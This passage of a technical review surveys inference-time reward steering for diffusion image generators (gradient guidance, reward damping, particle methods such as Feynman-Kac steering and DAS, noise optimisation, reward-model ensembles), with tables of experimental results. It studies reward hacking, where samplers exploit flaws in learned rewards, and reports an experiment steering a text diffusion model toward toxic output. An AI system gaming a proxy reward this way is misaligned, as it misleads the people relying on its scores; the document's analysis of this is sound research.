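In this Gaussian setting, drawing more look-ahead samples improves the estimate very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi compare the k-sample and one-sample samplers from the same starting noise, and prove that their outputs never differ by more than a constant times √(log k). This is because the estimate is a weighted average of k Gaussian draws, and such an average, however weighted, is expected to lie at most √(2 log k) standard deviations from the Gaussian's mean. That limit is 2.0 for k = 8, and doubling it takes k = 4,096.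 The error in the push grows in proportion to the distance from the reward's peak, so far from the peak, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

This is a limit on what extra samples can do rather than a measurement of their effect. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, give a more hopeful result for a closely related sampler, showing that the error from using N look-ahead samples shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The two results are compatible because the constant in front of 1/N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, their samplers needed as few as two to four look-ahead samples to beat guidance based on the average prediction, and improved strongly with more. For images, which have many thousands of dimensions, the guarantee may be uninformative for any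 N that is practical to run.

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose to correct the push directly. Since one look-ahead sample pushes too hard by a known factor, they divide λ by that factor:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λsₜ²), with sₜ² = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

They call this reward damping. Here σ² is the variance of the base distribution and sₜ² is the variance still undetermined at time t. With λ = σ² = 1, the guidance starts at a third of its full strength, reaches half midway and is at full strength at the end. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, damping recovers the tilted distribution exactly, with no extra computation. Images have no single σ, so a developer has to choose its value by eye. In a test with a reward that had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the excessive concentration.

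Damping does not carry over to guidance that follows the deterministic flow from x to a single finished image and differentiates the reward there. That method never moves the mean past the peak, but it concentrates the outputs even more. For q = 1, lowering λ until the mean moves the correct 67% of the way to the peak leaves only 11% of the variance, compared with 33% under exact tilting.

### Choosing between distant modes

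Many distributions have several modes, or separate clusters of likely outputs, which for an image generator might be different compositions for the same prompt. Exact guidance can draw a half-finished image toward a distant mode if the reward there is high enough, because hₜ includes every image that could still follow. A few look-ahead samples usually land in the nearest mode, and their gradients give only the slope of the reward there.

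Dandapanthula and Boffi give an example in which this failure is complete. It has two well-separated modes of equal size, and every output has reward 0 in the right-hand mode and −R in the left-hand one. Exact tilting puts a share of 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of the samples in the better mode, or 95% for λR = 3. Guidance with any finite number of look-ahead samples puts 50% there, the same as no guidance, because the reward is flat within each mode and so its gradient is zero.

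Best-of-n fixes this because it compares finished outputs. If each of n independent runs has an even chance of ending in the better mode, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 2^(−n). That is 75% for two runs, 94% for four and 99.6% for eight. Simulations matched these figures closely.

The repair does not correct toward the tilted distribution, however, because n is not tied to λ. When λR = 1, exact tilting puts 73% of outputs in the better mode. Two runs match that, and eight would far overshoot it. When λR = 5, about seven runs are needed to match exact tilting. A perfectly flat reward is also the worst case. With a smooth reward that reached both modes, guidance alone favoured the better one.

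On a two-dimensional checkerboard with 18 filled squares, guidance made the outputs too spread out rather than too concentrated. Exact tilting toward one area of the board gave a total variance of 0.46. Guidance gave 1.93 with one look-ahead sample and 1.40 with eight, because many runs stayed in squares far from the reward's peak.

### The FLUX.1 images

Dandapanthula and Boffi steered FLUX.1-dev with several rewards to see whether the same errors occur in a large image generator. Most of the evidence is example images, four for each setting. One reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the image. Undamped guidance raised this reward by removing the welder specified in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder. Under a reward for blueness, undamped guidance turned a fox's orange fur blue. Under ImageReward, it failed to produce the prompted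 split scene of a miner above and below ground.

These images cannot show whether the sampler caused the problem, because nobody can calculate the tilted distribution for FLUX.1. A perfect sampler might also remove the welder at the same λ, since the reward includes nothing about a welder.

The comparisons also used different guidance strengths. In four of the six sets, every undamped run had λ of at least 50. The damped runs had a nominal λ of 100, but their actual strength started at 18 or 33 and passed 50 only in the last tenth of the flow. Guidance acted in only five of the 28 steps, starting near the beginning, so much of the improvement may come from weaker guidance. A set showing an Indian market is better evidence for damping. Undamped guidance at λ = 50 brightened the lamps and left the rest dull, while damped guidance, which started at 67, improved the whole scene more evenly.

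The only FLUX.1 measurements are for a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the word was clearly readable. The table gives the model's average probability of answering yes, estimated from 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One look-ahead sample | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
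| Eight look-ahead samples | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One look-ahead sample, damped | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Without damping, guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, although with so few images the size of the drop is uncertain. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this result as reward hacking, but reward hacking should increase the reward. Best-of-16 selection brought all four methods to nearly the same level, so selection accounted for almost all of the improvement.

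### When the gradient exploits the reward

Gradient guidance with a learned reward pushes a sample toward whatever raises the score, including changes that people would not prefer. Best-of-n sampling can select samples with such changes only if the base model produces them. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most about 4.5 nats for 256 candidates, while gradient guidance has no comparable limit.

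Kim, Shin and colleagues measured the effects of gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ImageReward as the proxy. Universal Guidance raised the average ImageReward score from 0.00 to 0.33. On the same images, the score on HPS, another preference reward, fell from 0.263 to 0.236, and the GenEval score fell from 0.426 to 0.355. GenEval does not depend on preference data, so its decline is good evidence that the images matched their prompts less well.

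Both kinds of error probably contributed. Kim, Shin and colleagues blame the shortcut of scoring a single predicted image. They found that the shortcut's error grows in proportion to λ, and it pushes samples away from natural-looking images. DATE, a newer method that also adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, raised all four measures in the same test. With a deterministic sampler, though, it too lowered the HPS score, from 0.270 to 0.261.

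The guided images did not even have especially high proxy rewards for the time they took to generate. Universal Guidance needed 58 seconds to make four images, and the unguided generator could have made about 32 in that time. Keeping the best of every eight would have given an average ImageReward score of 0.95, based on the best-of-n results in the same paper.

### Meta Flow Maps and the ImageNet audit

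Better look-ahead samples should reduce the part of the error that comes from the sampler. Potaptchik and colleagues trained a network, called a Meta Flow Map, that turns a half-finished image and fresh noise into a plausible finished image in one step. Different noise gives a different guess, and the network makes it computationally practical to backpropagate the reward's gradient through each one.

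One test of guidance used ImageNet's tabby cat class and a prompt asking for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat. On each of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, guidance with a single look-ahead sample achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1000, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Because one-sample guidance also tends to overshoot, the higher reward does not by itself show that the sampler came closer to the tilted distribution.

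To check for reward hacking, Potaptchik and colleagues scored the images with the two rewards they had not used for steering. Neither score fell, whichever reward they steered with, and both often rose. Images steered with HPSv2 scored higher on PickScore than the best-of-1000 images did, and the reverse was also true. This is encouraging, although such rewards can share errors. The test was also easy, because the generator was already producing tabby cats and the reward only had to improve the picture.

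*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* (2026) describes a harder test with the same kind of sampler. For each of 50 pairs of ImageNet classes, the researchers set the generator to produce one class and gave the reward model a prompt for the other, so guidance alone had to change the image's subject. The pairs ranged from similar to very different, according to CLIP's comparison of the class names.

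Guidance worked when the classes were similar: when it steered pandas toward lions, a separate classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. When the classes differed by more than a certain amount, HPSv2 still scored the steered images at 0.34, close to its score when class and prompt matched. But two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14, and ImageReward scored the images at −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matching pairs. The images were also far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Steering with PickScore instead of HPSv2 produced the same pattern.

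Even perfect tilting might rarely produce the prompted subject, because a generator conditioned on pandas hardly ever makes something very different. A low probability for the prompted class therefore doesn't show on its own that the sampler failed. The reward was in error because HPSv2 gave a high score to images that did not match the prompt. The images also resembled neither class, which suggests sampler error as well, since a sampler that followed the base model should have stayed near the original class.

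The researchers warn that all their checks come from networks with similar, CLIP-style pretraining, and that they studied only one generator. No people judged the images. Similar pretraining would make the checks more likely to repeat HPSv2's mistake than to expose it, so their disagreement with HPSv2 is still some evidence that HPSv2 is wrong. But the checks may be unreliable on such unusual images. Adding a classifier's output to the reward preserved the class better but lowered the steering reward, and the researchers present this as a trade-off rather than a solution.

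### Optimising the starting noise

The gradient can also be used to change the noise that goes into the denoising steps, leaving the steps themselves alone. The sampler generates a complete image, computes its reward, sends the gradient back through the whole generation to the noise, adjusts the noise and starts again. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2025) introduced one such method, DNO, and reported that a simple version sometimes produced high-reward images outside the range of the pretrained model. To prevent this, DNO penalises noise that would be improbable as a random draw.

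Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, found that the penalty was not enough to keep images faithful to the prompt. When they optimised an aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", DNO produced an attractive image without a fly. When they rewarded darkness, it produced almost completely black images without the white cat in the prompt. Neither reward depends on the prompt, so an image could lose the prompt's content without scoring lower.

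A limit on the noise fails when noise that satisfies it still leads to an image the generator would not normally make. Zhai and colleagues argue that such limits cannot work because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. The fly and the black images are better evidence of the problem, since a different image for the same prompt may be just as good.

Their method, MIRA, places the limit on the image instead. Ideally it would penalise the KL divergence between the images produced by the adjusted noise and by the original noise. That divergence is intractable, so they add up the squared length of the diffusion model's score over the generation, weighted by the noise level, and call the total S. With S₀ as the total for the original noise, the method minimises

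−r + β(S₀ − S),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty as an upper bound on the KL divergence. As implemented, however, it becomes negative whenever S exceeds S₀, which a KL divergence never does, so it is better understood as a rule of thumb.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, MIRA's images won more than 60% of comparisons with strong competing methods, and people preferred them to DNO's in 80.3% of head-to-head comparisons. MIRA's aesthetic scores were lower than DNO's, so part of its advantage may come from less optimisation overall rather than from its particular penalty.

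Text-to-image generators usually compare their prediction for the prompt with a prediction for an empty prompt, then exaggerate the difference. A third approach, described in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2026), adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt rather than the image or the noise. The paper argues that changes to this representation correspond to meaningful changes in the image, so the optimiser cannot raise the reward through meaningless noise patterns. But if the reward model overrates a meaningful feature, such as garish colours, the optimiser may still be able to exploit that error.

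### Steering without the reward's gradient

Kim, Shin and colleagues guide generation without differentiating the reward. Their method, LiDAR, first makes quick drafts for the prompt, typically 50 images with five denoising steps each, and scores them. The paper calls these drafts lookahead samples, though each starts from fresh noise rather than a half-finished image. LiDAR then generates the final image, pulling it at every step toward high-reward drafts and away from low-reward ones.

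The push at noise level σₜ is

Σᵢ (wᵢʳ − wᵢ) x̂ᵢ / σₜ².

The weight wᵢ depends on how close draft x̂ᵢ is to the current state. Multiplying it by exp(λrᵢ) gives wᵢʳ, and each set of weights is scaled to add up to one. If two drafts are equally close and one has a much higher reward, its weight rises from one half to nearly one while the other's falls to nearly zero, and the push points from the worse draft to the better one. The formula comes from rewriting hₜ as an average over unsteered images, so it approaches the exact correction as the drafts become more numerous and more accurate.

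LiDAR's reward model scores only drafts that the generator made without guidance, so LiDAR cannot follow the reward's gradient to strange inputs. It still moves the image toward any draft that the reward model overrates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LiDAR raised the ImageReward score from 0.00 to 0.38, the HPS score from 0.263 to 0.276 and the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.478. Kim, Shin and colleagues say the gains were broad because drafts with high ImageReward scores also tended to score well on the other measures.

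LiDAR took 13 seconds to make four images, far less than Universal Guidance. Its advantage over selecting the best unguided images is less clear. The unguided generator could make eight images in about 14 seconds, and keeping the better one of each pair would give an ImageReward score of 0.41. Selection can also be combined with LiDAR, and choosing the best of eight LiDAR images gave 1.14, compared with 0.95 for the best of eight unguided images.

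More drafts did not always bring further real gains. On FLUX, going from 50 drafts to 100 raised the ImageReward score from 1.11 to 1.20, but the GenEval score stayed at 0.67.

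## What more particles converge to

Particle methods select among images while the generator is still making them, usually by sequential Monte Carlo. With more particles, the distribution of outputs comes closer to the reward-tilted distribution, including any weight it gives to images that exploit a flaw in the reward.

### Propagate, weight, resample

The sampler starts N particles from different random noise. It moves each one through some denoising steps, adding fresh noise at each step, then predicts the finished image and scores it. The predicted reward determines the particle's weight. The sampler then draws N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights, so some particles appear several times and others disappear. It repeats these steps until the images are finished.

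At the first scoring, a particle with predicted reward r̂ has weight exp(λr̂). At each later scoring, its weight is exp(λ(r̂_new − r̂_old)). Over a whole run, these weights multiply to exp(λr), where r is the reward of the finished image, because the intermediate predictions cancel. The tilted distribution reweights the base model by the same factor.

Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 at the first scoring. With λ = 1, their weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the best particle has 61% of the total weight. It receives 2.4 of the four new places on average, and each of the two worst has a 29% chance of surviving. With λ = 5, the best particle has over 99%, and all four new particles are copies of it 97% of the time.

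The effective number of particles, 1/ΣWᵢ², measures this concentration, where Wᵢ is particle i's share of the total weight. In the example it is 2.3 at λ = 1 and about 1 at λ = 5. A value close to 1 means the weights have collapsed onto a single particle, so resampling mostly copies that particle. The copies can still diverge through the fresh noise in later steps, but little noise remains late in generation, so copies made then often end up as near-duplicates.

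Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, attribute weight collapse to the order of the steps. In most versions, the sampler moves the particles much as the base model would, and only then applies the reward. If high-reward images are rare, most particles are in low-reward regions when the sampler scores them, and a few get nearly all the weight. Resampling less often slows the loss of variety. Kim and colleagues, for instance, resample only when the effective number of particles falls below a threshold.

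### The convergence guarantee

As N grows, the weighted share of particles in any set of images, such as those with garish colours, approaches that set's probability under the tilted distribution. Kim and colleagues prove this for their sampler under regularity conditions. Singhal and colleagues point out that the intermediate scores can be arbitrary, as long as the weights over a whole run multiply to exp(λr). Poor predictions therefore increase the number of particles needed but do not change the limit.

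The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles. The constant factor can be enormous. In Kim and colleagues' bound, it grows exponentially with λ times the range of the reward.

### How a small particle count can hide an exploit

In the invented base model from earlier, one output in 10,000 is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 4 and a true quality of −5. At λ = 2, exploits make up 15.4% of the tilted distribution. The simplest particle method generates N finished outputs, resamples them once with weights exp(2r) and returns one of the resampled outputs. The table shows what this method would produce.

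| Particles | Share of exploits | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 13.6% | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| No limit | 15.4% | 1.00 | −0.39 |

The target is the same in every row, and the sampler gets closer to it as N grows, but true quality peaks at about 0.40 near N = 50 and then falls. With 16 particles, only about one output in 630 is an exploit, so a developer could look through hundreds of images and conclude that λ = 2 is safe. The small particle count limits the damage, and that protection would disappear if a faster computer made it practical to run more particles.

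Resampling several times during generation makes rarer outputs reachable. If the particles move as they would under the base model, each round of selection among N particles can raise an output's probability at most N-fold. Five rounds with four particles can raise it up to 1,024-fold, compared with fourfold for best-of-4. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 could then appear in at most about 10% of outputs. This limit does not hold if the sampler also uses gradients to move the particles.

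Many implementations finish by returning only the particle with the highest reward. This adds best-of-n selection to the tilting, so the output no longer follows the tilted distribution, however many particles are used. In the example, the best of four independent draws from the exact tilted distribution at λ = 2 would be an exploit 49% of the time, and the best of 16 would be one 93% of the time. Results reported only for the top particle therefore reflect stronger optimisation than λ alone would produce.

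### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues tested Feynman-Kac steering on Stable Diffusion models, using ImageReward as the proxy. They set λ to 10 and resampled five times in 100 denoising steps. With λ at 10, a particle whose predicted reward is half a point higher than another's is 148 times as likely to be copied, so weight collapse is likely.

The table gives scores on GenEval, the object-detector test. The last two columns use the image with the highest ImageReward score.

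| Generator | One image | Fine-tuned version | Best of 4 | Four interacting particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | none tested | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Even two particles were enough to beat the fine-tuned versions. Most of the improvement came from picking the best of several images, since best-of-4 alone achieved 77% to 97% of the gain over a single image. The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on the choice of reward, because none of the fine-tuned models had been trained on ImageReward. Steering can also be combined with fine-tuning, and four particles raised the fine-tuned SDXL's score from 0.581 to 0.676.

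Interaction between particles raised the quality of the whole set. With four particles, the average particle from SD 2.1 scored 0.616, about the same as the best of four independent images. The particles' scores were similar partly because the particles were less varied. These runs gave more weight to particles with the highest predicted reward so far, which Singhal and colleagues found could leave the particles less diverse than weighting by the change in reward.

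Both rules have the same limit, so any difference between them is sampler error. On SD 2.1, the highest-so-far rule led by 0.038 on GenEval with four particles and by 0.020 with eight. On SDXL, its lead fell from 0.030 to 0.008. The gap also narrowed on the two smaller models, as the theory predicts.

An experiment with text shows how far the proxy score can exceed a held-out measure. To study rare harmful behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a small text diffusion model, towards toxic language, using one classifier as the reward and another as a check.

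| Sampler | Toxic according to the steering classifier | Toxic according to the held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 4 particles | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| 8 particles | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| 8 particles, several look-ahead samples each | 64.7% | 51.7% |

Going from four particles to eight raised the first rate by 30 percentage points and the second by 19. Adding look-ahead samples raised them by 11 and 3 points. Both rates were still rising, but a growing share of the gain was specific to the steering classifier. The look-ahead samples improved the intermediate scores, which made the sampler better at finding text that this classifier labels as toxic.

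Particles also improved scores more than gradients did, and in less time. On SD 1.5, gradient guidance with ImageReward took 20 seconds and raised the ImageReward score from 0.19 to 0.67, but GenEval rose only from 0.44 to 0.45 and the HPS score did not change. Four particles without gradients took 8 seconds and reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval. Combining the two methods raised these scores to 1.29 and 0.56 but took 55 seconds.

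### DAS and tempering

In Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), Kim and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted reward to move the particles. To keep the same target, they multiply each particle's weight by the probability of its latest step under the base model, divided by the probability of that step under guidance. If the gradient has pushed a particle somewhere the base model would rarely go, the particle loses weight and usually disappears.

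Their main addition is tempering, which increases the guidance strength gradually. After k denoising steps, the strength is λ multiplied by

(1 + γ)ᵏ − 1,

up to a maximum of λ. With their usual setting of γ = 0.008 and 100 steps, the strength is 8% of λ after ten steps, 49% halfway through and 100% after about 90. The reward therefore has little influence early on, when its predictions are least reliable. Kim and colleagues prove that tempering never raises their upper bound on the variance of the results. This is weaker than proving that the variance itself falls.

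They steered SD 1.5 with 16 particles and SDXL with four, using PickScore as the proxy and HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out rewards. They measured diversity with truncated CLIP entropy, which measures how widely the images spread in CLIP's feature space, and LPIPS, a learned measure of the visual distance between two images.

| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 with DAS | SDXL | SDXL with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
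| PickScore (proxy) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 (held out) | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward (held out) | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Truncated CLIP entropy | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Average LPIPS distance | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

All three rewards rose, and diversity hardly changed on SD 1.5. In the same experiments, fine-tuned models mostly had high proxy rewards but low diversity and poor held-out scores. Gradient guidance without particles preserved diversity but did not raise the proxy reward much.

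The researchers also varied the number of particles, using an aesthetic score as the proxy and ImageReward as the check. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both, whereas without it ImageReward was low even with 32. In another test, with PickScore as the proxy and one to 128 particles, DAS scored higher than best-of-n and plain sequential Monte Carlo on both PickScore and HPSv2 as computation increased.

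### Whether DAS avoids over-optimisation

Kim and colleagues argue that DAS avoids over-optimisation because it samples directly from the tilted distribution. Their evidence shows that DAS reduces sampler error, which is only one of the two possible causes of over-optimisation.

The comparison with and without tempering is the clearest sign of this. Both versions have the same final target, so the target cannot explain why their ImageReward scores differ. What the researchers call over-optimisation in the untempered version must come largely from how the sampler approaches the target. Tempering reduces it by avoiding strong early pushes based on poor predictions. Tests with mixtures of Gaussians, where the correct distribution is known, support this reading, as DAS found every mode and came closer to the tilted distribution than reinforcement learning, direct training on the reward's gradient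 or ordinary guidance.

The target distribution may still be vulnerable to over-optimisation. For PickScore, Kim and colleagues used λ = 10,000, so an advantage of 0.01 multiplies an image's probability by e¹⁰⁰. This could make even an extremely rare exploit dominate the tilted distribution. The average gain on SD 1.5 was 0.036, and if the reward's range is at least that large, the constant in the error bound includes a factor of at least e³⁶⁰. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that 16 particles come close to the target. Diversity scores may be good partly because the particles remain far from it. Very different images can have equally high PickScores, so a strongly tilted distribution could still be varied, but nobody has measured how varied this one is.

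Kim and colleagues tested a version of AlignProp fine-tuned with a KL penalty, apparently with the same coefficient as DAS, and it still lost diversity. They attribute this to the tendency of KL-penalised training to settle on a few modes. But a penalty this weak permits extreme outputs anyway, so the target itself may be partly responsible.

The held-out rewards are good evidence that the images at these settings improved. ImageReward is the more informative of the two, because HPSv2 shares a pretrained encoder with PickScore. However, no people rated the results, and both checks could miss an error that they share with PickScore. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* objects more broadly that methods that sample from the tilted distribution in pixel space or in a generator's compressed image space are prone to satisfying the reward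 through meaningless noise patterns. An exact sampler would produce such patterns only if the base model can, but a very large λ can make up for a very small base probability.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with a reward whose errors could be measured. They allowed each method only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor, trained a substitute reward on the answers and optimised the substitute, so the aesthetic predictor served as a gold reward. DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77, slightly below the 6.88 of SEIKO, a method that fine-tunes the generator. But DAS's images scored 1.25 on ImageReward, against −0.31 for SEIKO's. Both methods learned their substitute in the same general way, so most of the difference probably comes from how they optimised it. The result favours DAS as an optimiser, but the experiment did not test how DAS behaves as the particle count grows and the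 substitute's errors matter more.

### Better starting particles and learned look-ahead

Adding particles reduces sampler error but takes a lot of compute. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) instead improves the sampler's starting particles. In methods like DAS, how far the gradient moves a particle depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds, and that amount shrinks to zero as the image takes shape. A particle that starts in a poor region therefore has little chance to leave it later.

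Yoon and colleagues choose the starting noise x with probability proportional to p(x) exp(λr̂(x)), where p is the usual Gaussian distribution and r̂(x) is the reward of the image predicted from that noise. The simplest approximation is to draw many noise samples and keep the highest-scoring few. Yoon and colleagues instead make a series of small gradient-informed changes to the noise and accept or reject each one by a rule that preserves the intended distribution. In standard versions of this procedure, the step size has to shrink roughly with the cube root of the number of dimensions. For FLUX, which has 65,536 dimensions, the steps would have to be about 40 times smaller than in one dimension. Their method avoids most of this slowdown by using an update designed for very high-dimensional spaces.

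The method achieved the highest proxy reward on all three tasks tested, which were placing objects in specified positions, generating a requested number of objects and improving aesthetics. It also matched or beat the alternatives on held-out rewards. Predicting the image from pure noise usually works poorly, but it works better with recent generators trained to follow straighter paths from noise to image.

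Wang and colleagues instead improve how the particles move. They train a function to estimate the average exponentiated reward hₜ(x) and use it to favour promising steps before any resampling. If the estimate were exact, all particles would have equal weights, and even a single particle would follow the tilted distribution. Early estimates can be too noisy to learn from all at once, so they train in rounds, with a KL limit on how far each round can move the sampler. With the same computation at generation time, this raised the main rewards for both text and images but reduced diversity somewhat.

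If these methods work as intended, a few particles produce results that would otherwise require many. In the invented example, the methods would move the results closer to the bottom row of the table, where true quality is negative.

### Backtracking after faulty intermediate scores

An ordinary particle method cannot recover an image that it dropped because of a bad prediction. In *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, Jeon and Tao (2026) present CS-VGB, a sampler that can go back by moving repeatedly between a finished image and noisier versions of it. At each of several fixed noise levels, it can remove noise, add noise or stay where it is, and it is more likely to move toward states with high predicted reward.

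The method works like a random walk on a network of weighted links, where the walk is more likely to follow links with larger weights. In the long run, the time it spends at each point depends only on the total weight of the links that meet there. Jeon and Tao set the weights of links between noisy states using predicted rewards, which may be wrong, but they set the weights of links to finished images using the actual reward. In the long run, finished images therefore appear in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution, and faulty predictions only make the walk take longer to reach those proportions.

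They tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with deliberately distorted predictions. After 512 returns to a finished sample, the distance to the correct distribution was 2.78. After 32,768 returns, it was 1.07, compared with 1.00 for perfect predictions. With the same distorted predictions, particle resampling and gradient guidance kept giving some modes the wrong share of samples.

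The sampler compares several candidates for each move. For the guarantee to hold, it must include the state it has just left among the candidates for the move back. In a test with four candidates, leaving that state out increased the distance to the correct distribution from 0.88 to 2.26. The denoising steps must also exactly reverse the noising process. A trained network does this only approximately, and more computation does not remove the resulting bias.

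For images, Jeon and Tao used simplified versions of the search, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to them. They steered an ImageNet generator with HPSv2 on 100 class-prompt pairs. At the largest budget, about 65,000 network evaluations, their method reached an HPSv2 score of 52.0, compared with 45.7 for guidance that only removes noise. The held-out VQAScore, which measures whether the image matches the prompt, was also higher (0.778 against 0.745). Starting from images already found worked better than restarting from fresh noise, with HPSv2 scores of 45.6 and 39.2 at about 4,100 evaluations.

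This method tolerates errors only in the scores it predicts during generation. The proof assumes that the finished image's score is exact. If HPSv2 overrates a finished image, the exact version of CS-VGB gives that image all the extra probability that the wrong score implies.

### Rewards that are hard to tilt towards

No sampler can be both exact and fast for every reward, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) study when a pretrained diffusion model makes it possible to sample efficiently from the tilted distribution. This is always possible for linear rewards, and for rewards of the form xᵀAx that grow with distance from zero in a small, fixed number of directions. They prove that the problem is intractable in general for rewards of the form −xᵀAx, which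 favour outputs close to zero in certain directions. This holds even if only one direction matters, although the proof requires extremely large numbers in A.

The old puzzle of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums helps show why. A base model that assigns each number a random sign, +1 or −1, is trivial to build. Let the reward be −c times the square of the signed total. The reward is highest when the two groups balance, and for a large enough c nearly every sample from the tilted distribution is a solution, if one exists. Exact tilting would therefore solve the puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for long lists of very large numbers.

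The difficulty depends on the base model as well as the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example also used a reward that falls with squared distance from a point, but its tilted distribution had a simple formula. For the hard combinations of base model and reward that Moitra and colleagues identify, any method that converges to the tilted distribution will sometimes need an impractical amount of computation, whether it uses particles, learned look-ahead or backtracking.

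## Combining several reward models

Using several reward models together, called an ensemble, can reduce reward error, which a better sampler leaves in place. Each model scores every output, and a combination of the scores guides generation. If one model overrates an image for its garish colours, another may give it an ordinary score, so the mistake raises the combined score less. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

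### Four combination rules

Suppose reward models A, B and C score five images on the same scale. All the numbers are invented. The variance penalty subtracts half the variance of the three scores from their mean. The rejection rule uses the mean, or 0 if the standard deviation of the scores exceeds 1.

| Image | Scores from A, B, C | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty | Rejection |
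|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Good | 2.0, 1.5, 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Excellent but unusual | 3.0, 0.6, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Exploits A | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Exploits all three | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Among the first four images, the one that exploits model A ranks first both under A alone and under the mean. Averaging reduces A's error to a third of its size, but the error is still too large. If A had scored that image below 5.1, the mean would have picked the excellent image. The other three rules pick the good image. The drawback of their caution is that they rank the excellent image below the good one only because B underrates the excellent one. When the fifth image is added, all four rules pick the fifth.

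The rules require scores on comparable scales, but real reward models use different ones. When DAS steered Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore rose by 0.036 and ImageReward by 0.65, so the plain mean of the two would depend almost entirely on ImageReward. Developers can rescale each model's scores to the same average and spread, or average the rankings instead, as Ma and colleagues did. The rejection rule also depends on acceptable outputs scoring above zero, although the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

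### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that each of m models has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error combines m variances of σ² with m(m − 1) covariances of cσ²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)cσ²] / m² = σ²(c + (1 − c)/m).

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of c = 0.5, five models reduce it to 60%, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. At c = 0.9, five models reduce it only to 92%.

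This limits what an ensemble can add to best-of-n. In the earlier example where quality and noise had equal variance, picking the best of 100 candidates raised true quality by 1.77 standard deviations. Averaging five models with c = 0.5 would increase the gain to 1.98, and adding more such models could not raise it above 2.05. A noise-free proxy would give 2.51.

Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they do not share. The expected variance of the m scores around their mean is

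σ²(1 − c)(1 − 1/m),

which is exactly the part of σ² that averaging removes. For five models, it is 0.40σ² at c = 0.5 and 0.08σ² at c = 0.9. As the models' errors become more alike, their scores agree more closely and their average becomes less accurate. A variance penalty or a rejection threshold then has the least effect where the remaining error is largest, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles remain open to reward hacking when their members share error patterns.

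### The results of Coste and colleagues

The early evidence for ensembles came from language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with public models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the generator 1.4 billion, and the preference data covered 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

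They trained five proxies on each version and combined them by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. All five used the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer.

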